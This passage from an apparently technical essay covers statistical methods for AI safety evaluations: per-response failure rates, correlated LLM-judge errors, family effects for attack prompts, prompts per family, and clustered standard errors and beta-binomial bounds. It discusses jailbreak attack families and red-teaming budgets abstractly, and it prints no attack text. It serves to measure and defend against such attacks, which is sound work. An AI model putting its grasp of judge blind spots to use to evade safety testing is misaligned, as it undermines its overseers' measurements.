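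Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, there could have been anywhere from four to 20, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur argues that this per-response rate is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive single responses. The card also notes that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt went wrong. That is far above the overall rate, a sign that responses to that prompt are strongly correlated.

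The exact interval for the 328 prompts assumes that they are independent of one another. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information about dependence that a reader would need to adjust the interval.

### One judge for every response

Asking an automated judge to grade the same response several times adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, with ten ratings per item. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, so the evidence concerns capability grading. In the part of the data where half the answers were correct, ratings of the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93,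 so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

When a statistical model treated the judges' ratings as independent, its 95% intervals for their false acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 settings. Zhang and Martinez added one parameter for the correlation between ratings, which raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data. Estimating that parameter without human labels generally takes at least five ratings per item.

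A judge's mistakes can also affect the entire sample. Suppose equally reasonable judges would give failure rates with a standard deviation of $s$, and the evaluator averages the verdicts of $J$ of them. If the judges are right on average and the prompts are independent, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{s^2}{J}.$$

With a failure rate of 5% and $s$ equal to 2 points, one judge and 500 prompts give a standard error of 2.2 points. Using 5,000 prompts lowers it only to 2.0, while using three judges on the original 500 lowers it to 1.5. The second term disappears if the evaluator defines a failure as whatever this judge marks as unsafe, but few readers would interpret the result that way.

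*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these effects on 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. With three judges and three versions of the judging instructions, the projected standard error was 49% lower than with one of each, at nine times the cost. Using fewer items and more judges at the original cost would lower it by only 9%. Extra judges are therefore most worthwhile when running the model is expensive and automated grading is cheap.

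The wording of the judge's instructions had almost no effect of its own in Messing's data, but *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a large effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging six models on 400 harmful behaviours, different instructions changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points, and rewording that kept the same kind of instruction changed it by up to 20.1 points. The two results may be compatible, because Messing also found that the effect of wording varied from judge to judge. Such effects can cancel when averaged over three judges, but an evaluator with one judge can't average them out.

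*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the choice of judge, grading instructions and scale introduced more variation than the choice of prompts. Some judging errors are shared by prompts in the same family. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that comparisons can mislead when a judge's error rates differ between attack methods or between models. Maple and colleagues had to exclude one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because of a limitation in the automated evaluator. If such an error goes unnoticed, the model can appear to fail on a whole family of prompts, and a surrogate trained on those labels would direct more of the testing budget to that family.

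### Giving families a place in the surrogate

The remedy for BatchBALD's missing cause is to add an effect for each family. The surrogate's predicted score for prompt $i$ in family $F$ becomes

$$f_i=g(x_i;\theta)+u_F,\qquad u_F\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $g$ is the prediction from the prompt's text and $u_F$ shifts the whole family up or down. In a Gaussian surrogate, this adds $\tau^2$ to the covariance of every pair in the same family. Labels can then be independent given $\theta$ and all the family effects, and the second member of a family loses value once the first has a label. The evaluator should still choose prompts by how much they reduce the variance of the pool average, because family effects do not make BatchBALD take account of family size.

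*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses family effects in this way to analyse the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, with data from the evaluation organisation METR. These effects replace an earlier rule of thumb that reduced the weight of large families. A separate correlation parameter reduces the weight of repeated runs of one system on the same task.

A surrogate with a family effect needs the correct grouping of prompts into families and enough labels to estimate $\tau$. If it groups prompts by template when outcomes depend on the request, the family effect captures the wrong correlation. At a 5% failure rate, a few hundred labels may contain failures from only a handful of families. Results from earlier AI models can help estimate $\tau$, provided the new model has not learned to resist the same templates.

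### How many prompts to take from each family

If the pool contains many families of related prompts, it is best to draw families at random and take one prompt from each before taking a second from any. When families differ in size, the evaluator must also weight the labels to account for family size when estimating the pool's failure rate, because one prompt may represent a family of two or of 500.

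Taking several prompts from each family makes sense if starting a new family is expensive, for instance because someone has to build and check a new attack. Let each family cost $c_F$ to start and each graded prompt cost $c_P$. A budget $C$ pays for $k=C/(c_F+mc_P)$ families. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{p(1-p)}{C}\,(c_F+mc_P)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

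Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number of prompts per family:

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_F}{c_P}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} .$$

If adding a new family costs as much as grading ten prompts and the correlation within families is 0.3, the optimal number of prompts per family is 4.8. With a budget equal to the cost of grading 500 prompts, the evaluator could test five prompts from each of 33 families, for an effective sample size of 75. Testing one prompt from each of 45 families would give 45, and testing 25 from each of 14 families would give 43, despite requiring the most grading. If a new family costs only as much as grading one prompt, the optimum falls to 1.5. The optimum depends on the square root of the cost ratio, so a rough estimate of the costs is usually good enough.

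Randomly selecting attack families from a library of known attacks supports a claim about that library. Extending the claim to future attacks requires a judgement that they will resemble the known ones, because nobody has a complete list of future attacks to sample from.

### Standard errors that account for families

An evaluator who has already drawn families can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation. For each family, they add up the differences between its labels and the overall failure rate, then calculate

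$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat R)=\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{F=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{j\in F}(y_{j}-\hat R)\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose a model fails on 25 of 500 prompts, which are divided equally among 20 families. If all 25 failures come from one family, the standard error of the failure rate is 5.0 percentage points. If five families have five failures each, it is 2.0 points. The ordinary formula, which assumes the prompts are independent, gives 1.0 point in both cases.

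Resampling whole families of prompts serves much the same purpose for more complicated estimates. To evaluate multilingual safety training, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) resampled the original requests with replacement 2,000 times, keeping all translations and templates of each request together. This accounts for correlation between prompts that share a request, but it treats the templates as fixed, so the intervals do not include the variation that new templates would add.

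Both methods become unreliable with few families, and both give a standard error of zero when there are no failures. For a clean result, Kaur recommends a model of the dependence itself, such as the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. The chance of no failures in a family of $m$ is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i},\qquad a=p\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},\quad b=(1-p)\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

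If 500 prompts in 20 families of 25 produce no failures, and the correlation within families is 0.3, a beta-binomial model gives a 95% upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate. The binomial formula, which treats the prompts as independent, gives 0.6%. Putting the effective sample size of 61 into the binomial formula instead gives 4.8%, twice the beta-binomial bound, which illustrates why Kaur advises against that shortcut.

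The beta-binomial bound assumes that failure rates vary across families according to a beta distribution, which can't be checked when no prompt produces a failure. If instead 30% of families were all-or-nothing, meaning that either every prompt in the family produces a failure or none does, and the prompts in the rest were independent, the correlation would still be 0.3, but the bound would be 0.9%. The correlation can't be estimated without failures either, so it has to come from other models or earlier tests.

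When there are failures, hierarchical models can improve the estimates for individual families by pulling them towards the overall rate. With an overall rate of 5% and a within-family correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial estimate is 25% for a family with three failures in ten and 0.9% for a family with none in ten. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same kind of model to reduce the noise in results for tasks with few questions. Kawano and colleagues extend the approach to nested categories, so that an estimate for a small category can draw on the most closely related categories before the others. They start from a random sample in which every item has a known chance of selection, because fitting a hierarchical model to the labels cannot reveal that the sample is biased.

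### Holding back prompts and families

Part of the budget can be used to test a simple random sample of the pool, which checks the surrogate without relying on its correlations. With 50 random prompts and a failure rate of 5%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the sample can detect that the surrogate has missed a large group of failures, but not that it is slightly wrong.

The evaluator has to hold out whole attack families to test whether the surrogate can predict failures on unfamiliar attacks. If variants of one template appear in both the training data and the test set, the surrogate can do well by fitting that template. Kaur recommends reporting the difference in success between known and held-out attack families alongside the main result.

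Held-out families give a less precise estimate for the same number of prompts. If the failure rate is 5% and the correlation within families is 0.3, testing ten prompts from each of five families gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Testing five prompts from each of ten families reduces it to 4.6, so it is better to hold out a few prompts from many families than many prompts from a few.
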